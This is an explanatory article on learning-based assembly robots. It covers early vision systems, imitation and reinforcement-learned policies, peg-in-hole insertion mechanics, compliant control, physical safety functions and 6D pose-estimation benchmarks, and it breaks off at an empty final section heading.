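# Robots that learn to assemble parts: how they work, how they adapt, and how their safety is judged

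## What an assembly robot does, and what changes when it learns

An assembly robot is a motor-driven arm, or a pair of arms, that fits manufactured parts together. Most assembly robots in factories repeat a motion that an engineer has programmed, on parts that a feeder or fixture holds in known places. Since the 1970s researchers have also built robots that find the parts with cameras, and more recently robots whose movements come from a neural network trained on examples. Developers usually judge these newer machines by their success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task. People who work near a robot care about how likely it is to injure them. How well the success rate indicates that risk depends on what the robot does and on which parts of the machine protect people.

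### One job, from box to bracket

Car makers still leave many assembly jobs to people. In *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026), Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues, of Mimic Robotics and BMW, reviewed the manual operations at automotive sites, found about 40 that a robot might take over, and built test versions of several. In one, a two-armed robot takes a control unit, a housing with some of the car's electronics inside, out of a box and mounts it on an aluminium bracket. One fixed camera and two wrist cameras supply the images.

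The robot first puts the bracket on a jig, a holder that keeps it still. It then works out the control unit's pose, which is its position and orientation in space. Six numbers describe the pose. Next, the robot grasps the unit. If the unit sits slightly crooked in the hand, the robot has to allow for that when it lines the unit up with the bracket. As the robot inserts the unit, the two parts touch and resist each other, so small position errors produce forces. Finally, the robot checks that the unit is properly seated.

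In a long assembly, a failure in one step directly affects the next. *LABIT* (2026), a test set for long industrial assemblies, counts this as a defining feature of such work. One of the policies that Chisari and colleagues compared placed the bracket and picked up the control unit but never managed the precise insertion. In their trials, the experimenters themselves stopped any attempt that got stuck at one stage for 30 seconds and counted it as a failure.

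An engineer who programs this job in the ordinary way has to specify nearly everything beforehand. The terms used here come from a draft robotics vocabulary by the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2025). The engineer writes a task program, which is a set of motion instructions for this one task, and includes command poses, which are the poses the arm must reach. Often the engineer "teaches" these poses by pushing the arm to each one by hand or steering it there with a hand-held control. The program also needs a tool centre point (the reference point on the gripper), speeds, and sometimes the exact path between poses. Outside the program, the engineer must also set up a feeder that presents every control unit the same way round, fingers shaped to the part, a limit on how hard the arm may push, and a signal that counts as "seated".

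ISO also defines pose repeatability, which is how closely an arm returns to the same commanded pose. It describes only the arm, so if the control unit has slid five millimetres in its box, even a highly repeatable arm will miss it by five millimetres every time.

### Freddy II: learned recognition, programmed movement

Cameras were the first way around this. At the University of Edinburgh, Freddy II (1973–1976) assembled a toy car and a toy ship from a heap of wooden parts tipped onto its table. Its hand hung from a bridge, and the table moved underneath. *A Versatile Computer-Controlled Assembly System* (Pat Ambler, Barrow, Brown, Rod Burstall and Robin Popplestone, 1973) described the program, and the same five researchers published a fuller account in 1975.

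Recognition worked by comparing structures. The program took the outline of each bright shape on the dark table and cut it into segments, each a straight line or an arc of a circle. A segment had properties, such as length and curvature, and two segments stood in relations, such as their distance and relative angle. The stored description of a known part had the same form. To compare the two, the program did the following:

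1. It listed every pairing of an image segment with a model segment of similar properties.
2. It called two pairings compatible if the two image segments stood in roughly the same relation to each other as the two model segments did.
3. It searched for the largest set of pairings in which each was compatible with all the others (a "clique", in graph theory).

If the camera missed a segment or ran two together, only the pairings with that segment were affected, and the rest could still produce a match. The method could require a lot of computation, because $n$ pairings can contain as many as $3^{n/3}$ cliques that cannot be enlarged, or 59,049 for 30 pairings. The program therefore compared coarse properties first, such as the area of the whole shape, and compared segments only if those agreed.

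Moving Freddy II to a new product took less than a day. An operator laid each part under the overhead camera several times in every position it could rest in, and the program adjusted its description to the variation. Showing it half a dozen new parts and how to lay them out took about two hours, and programming the assembly took about four more. After that, Barrow and Brown and their co-authors report, the machine worked unattended and completed about nine assemblies in ten, taking an hour or two for each. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh Freddy Robot (Mid 1960s to 1981)* gives a much longer time of about 16 hours for the car and boat together, and attributes it to the slowness of the arm.

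Freddy II learned what the parts looked like, but its assembly movements remained a fixed sequence, which it carried out by touch, without the cameras. Ambler (2009), in *Robot memories*, recalls force sensors at the wrists that registered grip, weight and collisions. The robot could use these sensors to find a hole. It pressed the peg down, and if it met resistance, it backed off, moved a short way along a spiral and pressed again, until the peg went in. It then nudged the peg sideways to confirm that it was held. The spiral could cover a square of about four millimetres, in steps of one millimetre.

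It could cope with small misplacements but nothing worse. If the hand lost contact with a part, the assembly failed, and the program could not recognise a half-built car or take it apart. It had no three-dimensional models, planned nothing beyond choosing an empty spot on the table, and needed rigid, light-coloured parts. Writing gripper positions one after another was so tedious that the group later designed a programming language, RAPT, in which one could state that a block should lie against a surface or that a peg should line up with a hole.

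### What a policy replaces

A policy is a learned controller that turns camera images, forces and joint positions into the robot's next movements. On the control-unit job, it replaces the list of command poses, the paths between them and the hand-written rules for responding to contact. Nobody enters the unit's location. The job still uses the jig and the manufacturer's software that drives the joints.

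Chisari and colleagues' policy, FLUX-mimic, receives recent video frames, the robot's state and a written instruction. It predicts the next 20 steps of movement, which cover about 1.3 seconds at 15 steps per second. The robot carries out the first eight steps, which take about half a second, then switches to a newer prediction.

FLUX-mimic is a product of imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce movements that people have demonstrated. Here people steered the robots by remote control for 218.9 hours, across 20 tasks. (A further 76.8 hours of video came from people who did the work with their own hands, wearing cameras.) During training, a program takes a demonstrated movement $x$ and blends it with random noise $\epsilon$ in some proportion $t$:

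$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\epsilon$$

The network learns to predict the difference $\epsilon - x$, which is the direction from the movement to the noise. To generate a movement, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the images. During the same training, it also learns to predict the next frames of the video. Both prediction errors measure only how closely the output matches the recordings, so the policy picks up the demonstrators' level of care, and neither error identifies a movement as dangerous.

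In reinforcement learning, a robot, often a simulated one, tries many movements and is scored on its success. Training makes the policy more likely to choose the movements that score higher. *LABIT* cites its use for high-precision insertion guided by force readings, and for fitting pegs into holes. The designer has to include every requirement in the score. If only a completed insertion counts, a violent shove that works scores as high as a gentle push.

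A vision-language-action model is a policy built on a model first trained on images and text. It takes a written instruction and outputs movements. Chisari and colleagues used one called π0.5 for comparison, which had also learned from demonstrations on many robots, most of them with simple two-finger grippers. FLUX-mimic belongs to a newer family, video-action models, which start from a model trained to predict video and use its predictions to guide the movements. Developers hope that a network that has learned from video how objects move and deform will need fewer demonstrations of a particular job, though both kinds of model still need some.

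### Autonomy, adaptation and when it happens

Automation, autonomy and adaptation are different things, though writers on robots often confuse them. Automation means that a machine carries out a task without a person driving each step; a welding arm that repeats one motion all day is fully automated. ISO's draft and the published vocabulary, ISO (2021), both define autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". Autonomy comes in degrees, and the welding arm has little of it. The draft has no entry for adaptation, which here means a change in the robot's behaviour in response to changed conditions. A remotely steered arm whose springy wrist gives way on contact adapts a little but has almost no autonomy. However, an unsupervised robot will sooner or later meet a shifted box or a worn gripper, which is why IEEE's *Advancing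 Autonomous Robot Development and Adoption Through Standards* treats adaptive mechanisms as a condition of greater autonomy.

The timing of a robot's adaptation matters a good deal to anyone who has to judge it. When the robot adapts within a single motion, the controller stays the same and only its output varies. Freddy II's spiral search worked this way, as does FLUX-mimic when it makes a new prediction from new images. A test can cover such adaptation if the testers vary the right conditions.

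To adapt the robot to a new job, people record new demonstrations, retrain the network and install the result. Chisari and colleagues studied how much demonstration data this takes on a different task, placing soft foam covers into slots. They used between one and 32 hours of demonstrations, in addition to the initial training on video. The retrained network is a new controller, so trials of the old one are weak evidence about it, even if the arm, gripper and product name are the same.

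A robot may also keep learning in service, so its network changes as it works. There is then no fixed version to test, and any measured success rate describes an earlier version of the controller. FLUX-mimic's trials avoided this problem by using checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at a given point in training.

### Routes to harm, and what protects people

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a moving arm or the sharp edge of a bracket. Risk is how likely that harm is, combined with how bad it would be. A moving arm is the same hazard behind a locked fence as beside an open bench, but the risk is much lower behind the fence because people can't easily reach the arm. The EU's Machinery Regulation, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, assesses categories of machine by the combined probability and severity of harm, taking into account how often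 people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way.

An assembly robot can hurt people by striking or trapping them. The trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety (2018), summarising a manual of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), puts collisions and crushing first among robot accidents, and the research institute NIOSH names the same hazards. OSHA's *Robotics* describes a 1984 case in which a robot pinned a worker against a steel safety pole after he entered its working range to do maintenance.

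The robot can also drop or throw a part. The OSHA manual's class for mechanical failures includes the breakdown of tooling and grippers, but a policy can release a control unit even when the gripper works properly. The robot can also deliver a badly assembled product that fails later. A control unit that is not quite seated on its bracket may work loose after months on the road, endangering the driver rather than anyone in the factory.

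A success rate is more relevant to some of these routes than to others. FLUX-mimic mounted the control unit in 85% of attempts with dexterous hands and in 50% with grippers. These percentages do not show whether a failed attempt left the unit harmlessly in its box or dropped it on the floor. A successful attempt may also have swung the arm fast through a space where somebody could have been standing. Even for faulty products, where the success rate looks most relevant, the dangerous cases are those that pass the check and count as successes.

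Machine builders therefore use separate functions to protect people. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure against a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. Stopping the arm when a person comes near is a safety function, but holding the control unit firmly is usually part of the task, even though a dropped unit can break a toe.

Machine learning can be used to do the task, as in FLUX-mimic, or to protect people. A neural network that spots people in a camera image and triggers a stop would be protective, so it would need different evidence, such as how often it misses a person and how quickly the arm stops once a stop is triggered. The law also makes this distinction. Under the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess safety components whose machine-learned behaviour is wholly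 or partly "self-evolving".

In June 2025 the German research organisation Fraunhofer stated that nobody could yet show that AI-generated movements are safe to the level safety standards require. Its engineers left the learned controller unchanged and added a separate safety system called PARU. A projector draws a line of light around the robot and the part it is about to pick up, and the system compares the images from two cameras with the images it expects. If a hand breaks the line, the images no longer match and the robot slows down or stops. If a camera or the projector fails, the whole system switches off. PARU needs only the robot's current state and the line, so it does not depend on how the controller works. It guards against the first route to harm, but it would not stop a flying part or detect a badly seated control unit.

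## Mechanics: why parts jam and how a compliant arm fits them together

One policy that Chisari and colleagues tried on the control unit could pick the unit up but never inserted it. Engineers usually study insertion in its simplest form, a round peg going into a round hole. Much of the classical theory comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Draper Laboratory, which began research on "part mating" in 1973. Simunović's MIT doctoral thesis, *An information approach to parts mating* (1979), was an early product of this research. In 1982 Daniel Whitney published the conditions under which rigid parts fit together, along with force models that he checked by experiment.

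### What happens on the way in

A peg usually arrives slightly to one side of the hole and slightly tilted. Hennessey (1982), in *Compliant Part Mating and Minimum Energy Chamfer Design*, divides a successful insertion into five phases:

1. Chamfer crossing: the tip lands on the chamfer, the sloping edge around the mouth of the hole, and slides down it towards the centre.
2. One-point contact: the peg is inside and touches the hole in one place.
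3. Two-point contact: the peg is still tilted, and now touches both walls, with its tip on one side and at the rim of the hole on the other.
4. One-point contact again, as the peg straightens.
5. Line contact: the peg stands upright and rests along one wall.

The contact force abruptly changes direction where the chamfer ends and the hole begins. The force needed to push the peg down can jump there, even though the peg hardly moves. The chamfer's slope also affects how much energy it takes to cross. Hennessey calculated the slope that takes the least energy, then made aluminium chamfers with that slope, a flatter one and a steeper one. The other two were predicted to need 18% and 22% more energy, but needed 29% and 18% more in the experiment. The calculated slope was therefore the best of the three, though the theory predicted the extra energy for the others only roughly.

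The classical analysis is two-dimensional and quasi-static, meaning it assumes the parts move so slowly that their momentum doesn't matter and the forces balance at every instant. Whitney's version also assumes that the peg and hole are rigid. The analysis represents friction by a single number, the coefficient of friction $\mu$, which is the largest friction force two surfaces can produce divided by the force pressing them together.

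### Wedging: too much tilt

How much tilt a peg can have depends on the clearance relative to the size of the hole. For a hole of diameter $D$ and a peg of diameter $d$, the clearance ratio is

$$c = \frac{D-d}{D}$$

A 20.00 mm hole and a 19.95 mm peg have a clearance ratio of 0.0025.

Suppose the peg tilts by an angle $\theta$ and touches both walls, with its tip at depth $l$. The geometry requires that

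$$D\cos\theta = d + l\sin\theta$$

For small angles in radians, this gives $l/D \approx c/\theta$, so a peg with more tilt touches both walls at a shallower depth. In the example, a peg tilted by one degree touches both walls at about 3 mm, and one tilted by a quarter of a degree at about 11 mm.

At each contact, friction lets the force between the surfaces tilt away from the perpendicular, up to a slope of $\mu$, the coefficient of friction. If the line between the two contact points tilts less than that, the two walls can push directly against each other through the peg. In this condition, which engineers call wedging, the peg is squeezed in place and pushing down harder doesn't free it.

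The line between the contacts rises by $l$ over a width of about $D$, so wedging is possible when $l/D$ is less than $\mu$. Putting in $l/D \approx c/\theta$ gives the condition in the lecture notes of Whitney (2004), *Rigid Part Mating*: wedging can happen if, at two-point contact,

$$\theta > \frac{c}{\mu}$$

With a friction coefficient of 0.3, the peg in the example can tilt by up to $0.0025/0.3 = 0.0083$ radians, or about 0.48 degrees. If the peg is 100 mm long, that tilt moves its top less than a millimetre to the side.

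A peg that exceeds the limit may still go in, since the limit only marks where wedging becomes possible. The limit applies to the tilt at two-point contact, so a peg can start out more crooked if something straightens it before then. The peg can enter the hole at a much larger tilt, up to $\sqrt{2c}$, which is about 4 degrees here. Between half a degree and 4 degrees, it can enter and then get stuck.

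For the same gap, larger parts allow less tilt. Lian, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Hierarchical Policy Learning for High-Precision Cylindrical Assembly under Tight Tolerances*, trained a robot to fit a 169.90 mm shaft into a 170.00 mm hole. The gap is twice as wide as in the example, but with the same friction the parts allow only about 0.11 degrees of tilt. Their robot typically corrects the angle before the position, which makes sense given such a small limit.

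### Jamming: a push in the wrong direction

A peg jams when the arm pushes it in the wrong direction. Suppose the arm presses the peg down with force $F_z$ and sideways against one wall with force $F_x$. Friction with the wall resists downward movement with a force of up to $\mu F_x$. If that is more than $F_z$, the peg stops. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, this happens when the sideways force is more than about 3.3 times the downward force.

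Twisting can jam the peg as well. A twisting moment $M$ at two-point contact presses the peg against both walls, each with force $M/l$, and both contacts produce friction. The peg jams if

$$M > \frac{F_z\,l}{2\mu}$$

With a downward push of 20 newtons and the peg's tip 6 mm deep, the limit on twist is 0.2 newton-metres. At 12 mm the limit doubles, because the same twist acts over a longer lever and presses less hard on the walls. Whitney's diagram of sideways forces and twists shows more generally that the range of acceptable pushes widens as the peg goes deeper.

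A robot can free a jammed peg just by changing the direction or balance of its push, but a wedged peg has to come loose and straighten before the robot can continue. Goli et al. (2024), in *Jamming problems and the effects of compliance in dual peg-hole disassembly*, warn that jamming and wedging can damage the parts and the robot, and that they also occur when robots take parts out.

### Why a stiff arm pushes so hard

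Stiffness is the force it takes to move something out of position by a given distance. If an arm is commanding a position that the peg cannot reach because a wall is in the way, the sideways force is roughly

$$F = K\,\Delta x$$

where $K$ is the combined stiffness of arm, gripper and parts, and $\Delta x$ is the position error. Take a stiffness of 200 newtons per millimetre, as an illustration. An error of half a millimetre then produces 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10 kg load. At a friction coefficient of 0.3, the arm has to push down with more than 30 newtons just to keep the peg moving. With a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre, the same error produces half a newton.

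More accurate machines would help, but Whitney argues that perfect accuracy costs too much. He advises planning large movements to prevent errors, but expecting errors in small ones and arranging for the parts to go together anyway. Correcting these errors with the whole arm is difficult because the arm is heavy. The torque needed to swing a mass $M$ at the end of an arm of length $L$ in a time $T$ is proportional to $ML^2/T^2$. Whitney estimates from his own body that, with the same torque, his whole arm would take about nine times as long as his hand alone to make a comparable movement.

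Whitney also calculated that a robot crossing a chamfer at 25 cm per second with an error of about 1.3 mm would have to make corrections at up to 50 cycles per second. He concluded that no arm with a practical reach could do so. Computers can calculate commands much faster than that, but the arm's own mass limits how quickly it can respond.

### The remote centre compliance

One solution is to put something soft between the arm and the peg. When two springs are connected end to end, the softer one largely determines their combined stiffness. Adding a wrist with a stiffness of 5 newtons per millimetre to an arm with a stiffness of 200 gives a combined stiffness of about 4.9, so the half-millimetre error produces a force of 2.4 newtons instead of 100.

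An ordinary springy wrist bends at a point above the peg, so when the chamfer pushes the tip sideways, the peg tilts. This tilt corrects the position error but can lead to wedging.

Draper's engineers found a way to avoid this in the mid-1970s. Anything on a springy mount has a compliance centre, a point where a sideways push shifts it without turning it. Watson's patent, *Remote center compliance system* (1978), describes a device whose centre of rotation lies some distance away from it. Mounted on the wrist, the device can put the compliance centre at or near the tip of the peg. The chamfer's push then shifts the peg sideways without tilting it. At two-point contact, the twist from the walls turns the peg about its tip and straightens it.

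The device does this without sensors, motors or a program. With the compliance centre at the tip, Whitney measured almost no insertion force once the peg had crossed the chamfer.

The remote centre compliance, or RCC, is still sold. ATI's *RCC Remote Center Compensators* describes a device intended for vertical insertion, with two aluminium plates and three to twelve flexible pads, depending on the model. The distance to the compliance centre is built into the device, so a much longer or shorter peg may need a different model.

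The RCC protects the peg and the hole from small errors, but it offers little protection to people. It can give way only a limited distance, and ATI fits steel pins to guard against overload. Some versions have a lock that makes the wrist rigid. A fast-moving arm can hit someone in its way with most of its mass, whose effect the quasi-static theory leaves out.

### Impedance control: a spring made by software

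A robot can also imitate a spring with its motors. Neville Hogan set out the general method, impedance control, in 1985. Instead of making the arm reach a position at any cost, the controller regulates the relation between its movement and the force it exerts. In a simple form, the force is

$$F = K(x_d - x) + B(\dot{x}_d - \dot{x})$$

Here $x_d$ is the desired position, $x$ is the actual position, and the dots denote velocities. Many times a second, the controller measures the arm's position and velocity, calculates $F$, and sets the motors to produce it.

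The stiffness $K$ determines how strongly the arm pulls towards the desired position. Low stiffness keeps contact forces small but makes the arm less accurate. If friction holds the peg back with 5 newtons, an arm with a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre comes to rest 5 mm short of its target. The damping $B$ opposes differences between the arm's actual and desired velocity and takes energy out of the movement. Too little damping lets the arm bounce or oscillate on contact, and too much makes it sluggish. For an arm that behaves like a mass $m$, the smallest damping that prevents oscillation is $2\sqrt{Km}$.

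Stiffness and damping can differ by direction. An engineer can make the arm soft sideways and firmer along the hole, or define the spring at the tip of the peg, so that the software does much the same as an RCC. Unlike an RCC, the software can change its behaviour from one task to the next. However, Whitney notes that active force control can be slow or unstable, whereas a passive device is stable.

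Impedance control doesn't by itself limit the total force. If an arm with a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre is blocked 100 mm short of its desired position, it pushes with 100 newtons. The programmer or policy that chooses the desired position therefore also influences the force. Keeping the force below what a human body can tolerate requires a separate limit.

### Errors that compliance cannot correct

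According to the theory, compliance can absorb errors if the parts are rigid, the tip lands on the chamfer, and the tilt at two-point contact stays below $c/\mu$. The contact forces then guide the peg in.

Schimmels and Peshkin (1992), in *Admittance Matrix Design for Force Guided Assembly*, looked for a general principle for setting an arm's response to force so that every possible contact would reduce the misalignment. This works only if the force at each misalignment contains enough information to determine a movement that reduces the error. They call parts that meet this condition "force-assemblable".

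If a peg lands on a flat surface 5 mm from the hole, the surface pushes it straight up. The push would be the same if the hole were 5 mm to the other side, so no setting of the springs can guide the arm toward the hole. The robot has to search, as Freddy II did with its spiral, or find the hole with a camera, which adds its own measurement errors.

Friction is another difficulty because engineers rarely know it exactly and it changes with oil, dirt and wear. In the 20 mm example, the permitted tilt falls from 1.4 degrees at a friction coefficient of 0.1 to 0.24 degrees at 0.6. A process that works on clean parts could start to jam them by wedging after a change of supplier, even if the robot stays the same.

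Snap fits break the assumption that parts are rigid, because the latch has to bend before it clicks into place. The force therefore rises even during a correct insertion, and a controller that treats rising force as a sign of misalignment may back off too early. *The Motion of Planar, Compliantly Connected Rigid Bodies in Contact* (1993) extends the theory to such parts by modeling them as a rigid body with members attached by torsional springs, which resist twisting. In *On The Motion of Compliantly-Connected Rigid Bodies in Contact, Part II*, Donald and Pai used an algorithm of this kind to design parts that are easy to put together and, if desired, hard to take apart.

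Cables are even harder. Six numbers describe the pose of a rigid peg, but a cable can bend in any number of ways between the gripper and the plug, and it may buckle when the robot pushes it.

### Learned policies on top of compliant controllers

Engineers can often handle these cases one at a time by writing a search pattern for one part and a force threshold for another. But they have to repeat the work for new parts, and avoiding that repetition is much of the appeal of learning. The idea predates modern neural networks. Vaaler (1991), in *A Machine Learning Based Logic Branching Algorithm for Automated Assembly*, used force readings, the results of recent moves and experience from earlier assemblies to handle uncertainty about the peg's position relative to the hole.

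*Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that uses two wrist cameras, a force sensor, and the positions and speeds of the joints. Fifteen times a second, the policy outputs a small change in the desired pose, which an impedance controller turns into motor commands. The researchers kept the controller's stiffness and damping fixed across all four tasks.

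This division of labour makes sense mechanically because the compliant controller handles contact between the policy's decisions. An arm moving at 50 mm per second covers about 3.3 mm between two decisions of a policy that runs at 15 per second. If the stiff arm from the earlier example hit a wall just after a decision, the force would reach more than 600 newtons before the policy could respond, assuming nothing slipped or broke first. With a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre, the force would be about 3 newtons.

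In one task, the robot succeeded in 29 of 30 trials at inserting a 16 mm peg with a gap of about 0.1 mm all round. Without cameras, the policy succeeded in only 5–9% of simulated attempts across the four tasks, which fits the classical point that a robot often cannot locate a hole by touch alone. With cameras but no force readings, the average success rate on the real robot fell from 93.3% to 75.8%.

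However, the policy could not control tilt. It could only move the gripper and turn it about the vertical axis, while the controller kept the gripper upright. The peg also had a fairly large tolerance for tilt. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, Whitney's formula gives it about 2.4 degrees before wedging becomes possible, five times as much as the 20 mm example. The policy's success rate is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle tighter fits or parts that arrive tilted. Wang and colleagues judged success by the final pose and contact conditions, so the rate also doesn't measure the largest force during insertion.

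Other systems let the policy adjust the compliant controller itself. In *Learning-Based Strategy for Composite Robot Assembly Skill Adaptation* (2026), Abuibaid, Wagner and colleagues started with a conventional controller that regulates position in some directions and force in others, then used reinforcement learning to train a policy that adds corrections to the controller's commands. They present this as a safer way to learn because the robot explores only small changes to a controller that already works. In simulation, this did better than the conventional controller alone, but they have not yet tested it on a real robot.

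Their policy also sets the controller's stiffness and chooses which directions respond to force. It can therefore make the arm stiffer, so the conventional controller underneath does not guarantee gentle contact. The training score adds 500 points for an insertion and subtracts 80 for a collision and a small amount for force errors, so an insertion with one collision can still score high. Anyone who relies on the arm being soft would need limits on stiffness and force that the policy cannot change.

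## Test sets: how well robots recognise parts and judge their position

A compliant arm can guide a peg into a hole only if the peg first reaches the chamfer, and learned robots mostly use cameras to get it there. Researchers usually test how well a program locates parts by using recorded images, without a robot. They photograph parts, establish the true pose of each part in each picture, and measure how often the program finds it. The best-known collection of such test sets is BOP, the Benchmark for 6D Object Pose Estimation ("6D" refers to the six numbers of a pose). Its organisers have run public competitions since 2017.

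### From an image to a pose

Suppose a bracket lies in a tray and the robot has the bracket's CAD model, the digital drawing of its three-dimensional shape. Most systems then work in stages:

1. Detection: the program draws a box around anything in the image that might be the bracket.
2. Segmentation: it marks which pixels in the box belong to the bracket.
3. Proposal: it compares those pixels with pictures of the CAD model rendered from many directions. The best match gives a rough pose.
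4. Refinement: it shifts and turns the model in small steps until the model fits the image more closely.
5. Scoring: it attaches a confidence number to each pose and discards duplicates.

FreeZeV2.1, which won the 2024 competition for parts the systems had not trained on, pairs points in the image with similar-looking points on the CAD model, according to *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (Nguyen, Tyree and colleagues, 2025). It calculates poses from small groups of pairs and favours a pose that many other pairs support. To refine the pose, it uses a depth camera, which measures the distance to the surface at each pixel. It pairs every measured point with the nearest point on the model, moves the model to shrink the gaps, and repeats. This only works if the rough pose is nearly right, because a model that starts upside down will usually settle into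 the best upside-down fit.

A system that has no CAD model of a part can build its own description of it from reference images. *IndustryShapes* (Sapoutzoglou, Vaggelis and colleagues, 2026) supplies two video sequences of each part for this purpose, with the part resting in a different orientation in each.

Older systems need a network trained on each part, so every new product requires new training images. RACE-6D, a 2026 system on BOP's website, still works this way, with a single network for detection and pose. Since 2023, BOP has also tested systems on parts they were not trained on. In one version of this test, a system gets a CAD model and at most five minutes on one graphics processor to prepare.

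### What counts as a correct pose

BOP's main measure of error in space takes the point on the part's surface that the estimate misplaces the most:

$$e = \min_{S}\,\max_{x}\,\lVert \hat{P}x - \bar{P}Sx \rVert$$

Here $x$ runs over the points on the surface, $\hat{P}$ is the estimated pose and $\bar{P}$ is the true one. $S$ runs over the turns that leave the part looking the same, such as a sixth of a turn for a hexagonal nut, so the program is not penalised for choosing an equivalent orientation. A similar measure calculates the error in the image instead of in space, and another compares only the visible surface.

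An estimate is correct if its error is below a threshold. BOP scores the program at several thresholds and averages the results. In its older task, localisation, the program gets a list of the parts in the picture, and BOP reports average recall, the share of those parts for which the program finds a correct pose. In detection, the program has to identify the parts without a list, and BOP reports average precision, which also falls when the program reports parts that aren't there.

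### Household objects and industrial parts

NVIDIA entered FoundationPose on BOP's leaderboard in 2024, and it was an early strong performer on new objects. The table compares its localisation results with those of two entries from 2026. YCB-V contains household objects, while T-LESS and ITODD contain industrial parts, most of which have no colour or markings.

| System | YCB-V (household) | T-LESS (industrial) | ITODD (industrial) | Seconds per image |
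|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundationPose, August 2024 | 88.9% | 64.6% | 58.0% | 29.3 |
| WAPR.v2, March 2026 | 91.5% | 81.7% | 79.8% | 50.8 |
| WAPR.v2.1 with a fast detector, February 2026 | 88.3% | 73.1% | 70.5% | 0.7 |

The times are only a rough guide because they are averages over seven test sets and competitors measured them on their own computers. Most of the recent progress has been on industrial parts. Scores on household objects were already close to 90% in 2024, when the ITODD score was 31 points lower. With WAPR.v2, the gap is 12 points. The fast version is still less accurate, scoring about three points lower on household objects and nine points lower on each of the industrial sets.

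In 2025 BOP added test sets for bin picking, in which a robot takes parts out of a heap. BOP (2025) lists three: IPD from the robotics company Intrinsic, XYZ-IBD from XYZ Robotics, and a version of ITODD with several camera views. *SDT-6D* (2025) describes IPD as 1,232 real scenes with ten kinds of part, photographed by 13 cameras. XYZ-IBD contains 15 metal parts in random heaps, according to *BioDet* (2025), and ITODD has 28 parts.

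On the harder detection task, a system called 3PT-Pose had the highest overall score for new parts on BOP's industrial leaderboard in March 2026, at 88.1%. It combined several views and took about 31 seconds per image. The best single-view entry with results on all three sets scored 71.4% and took 89 seconds per image. A version of that system that took about one second scored 61.0%. Training still helps at that speed, since a one-second version for known parts scored 70.2% on BOP's separate leaderboard for those parts.

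3PT-Pose scored 98.4% on IPD but 81.6% on XYZ-IBD. Intrinsic, which supplied the IPD images, also presented IPT, an earlier system in the same family, at a 2025 workshop listed by R6D (2025), the workshop series behind BOP. The XYZ-IBD score is therefore probably the better guide to how 3PT-Pose would do with another company's parts and cameras, though Intrinsic's involvement is not a sign of cheating.

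### Why some parts are hard

A perfectly symmetrical part is difficult for a network that outputs a single pose, because several poses are correct for the same image and a compromise between them can match none. Near-symmetry is worse for assembly. For example, a car bracket might look the same both ways round except for one small hole. If the hole is out of sight, the image fits two poses, but the bracket will fit onto the car in only one of them. A second camera on the other side can show which pose the bracket is in.

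Shiny and transparent parts disturb depth measurement. Many industrial depth cameras project a pattern of light and calculate distance from where the pattern lands. Polished metal reflects the pattern away from the camera or onto a neighbouring part, which leaves holes in the depth image or adds surfaces that don't exist. Highlights also move when the lamp or camera moves, so the program may mistake the edge of a reflection for an edge of the part. Much of the light passes through a transparent part, so the camera measures whatever is behind it. These problems are common enough to have their own competition, described in *TRICKY 2025 HouseCat6D Object Pose Estimation Challenge with Specular and Transparent Surfaces* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

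In a heap, parts hide each other and identical copies lie edge to edge, so a program can easily mistake the end of one part and the middle of the next for a single part. In *Lessons and Winning Solutions in Industrial Object Detection and Pose Estimation*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that their detector completely missed some parts from one camera but detected them easily from another. They pooled the estimated poses from several views, ranked them by confidence, and deleted any pose whose centre was too close to that of a higher-ranked one. This raised their score on IPD from 41.1% to 56.8%, but also increased the time per image from 4.9 to 11.5 seconds.

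Mix-ups between near-identical variants are the hardest errors to notice. Huang and colleagues' single detector confused parts that looked alike, so they trained a separate detector for each kind. Detection accuracy was 80.9% with separate detectors and 61.4% without. However, their program also used a list of the parts present in each scene, which the bin-picking competition allowed and BOP's detection task forbids. A factory could supply such a list from its production plan, but the list would be wrong if somebody filled the bin with the wrong variant, which is the case that matters.

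Training on the parts used in a test does not always help. Huang and colleagues' system trained on synthetic images of the IPD parts scored 30.9%, while an adapted FoundationPose that had never trained on those parts scored 58.1%. They attribute the gap to differences between synthetic and real industrial images.

### An error budget for a tight fit

Even a correct pose is rarely accurate enough to complete a tight insertion by itself. Take the 19.95 mm peg and 20.00 mm hole from the mechanics of insertion. The clearance is 0.05 mm, so the peg can be only 0.025 mm off centre before it touches the rim. Suppose a fixed camera looks down from 500 mm, where each pixel covers 0.5 mm of the scene. The following errors are illustrative:

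- Camera error: the program locates the hole to a fifth of a pixel, or 0.1 mm.
- Calibration error: the robot's stored value for the camera's direction is wrong by 0.05 degrees. Over 500 mm, that shifts the hole by 0.44 mm.
- Grasp slip: the peg moves 0.2 mm between the fingers.

If all three point the same way, the total is 0.74 mm. If they are independent, their combined size is typically

$$\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.44^2 + 0.20^2} \approx 0.49\ \text{mm}$$

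This is about 20 times the permitted offset. A perfect camera would barely help, since the other two errors still combine to 0.48 mm. For three equal errors to combine to 0.025 mm, each would have to be about 0.014 mm, and the camera's direction would have to be accurate to within 0.0017 degrees.

If the chamfer is 1 mm wide, even the worst-case error of 0.74 mm puts the peg on the slope, and a compliant wrist can then let it slide into the hole. A camera on the wrist also helps because it can photograph the peg and the hole together, which cancels much of the calibration error unless the peg or the fingers block the view.

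Huang and colleagues' competition counted a pose as correct at thresholds from 2 mm to 20 mm, which are much looser than the fit. Even at 2 mm, a 100 mm peg can pass while tilted by 2.3 degrees about its middle, nearly five times the tilt at which wedging becomes possible in the 20 mm example. High scores show that a robot can find the part and probably pick it up, but they are weak evidence that it can insert the part.

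### What an average score leaves out

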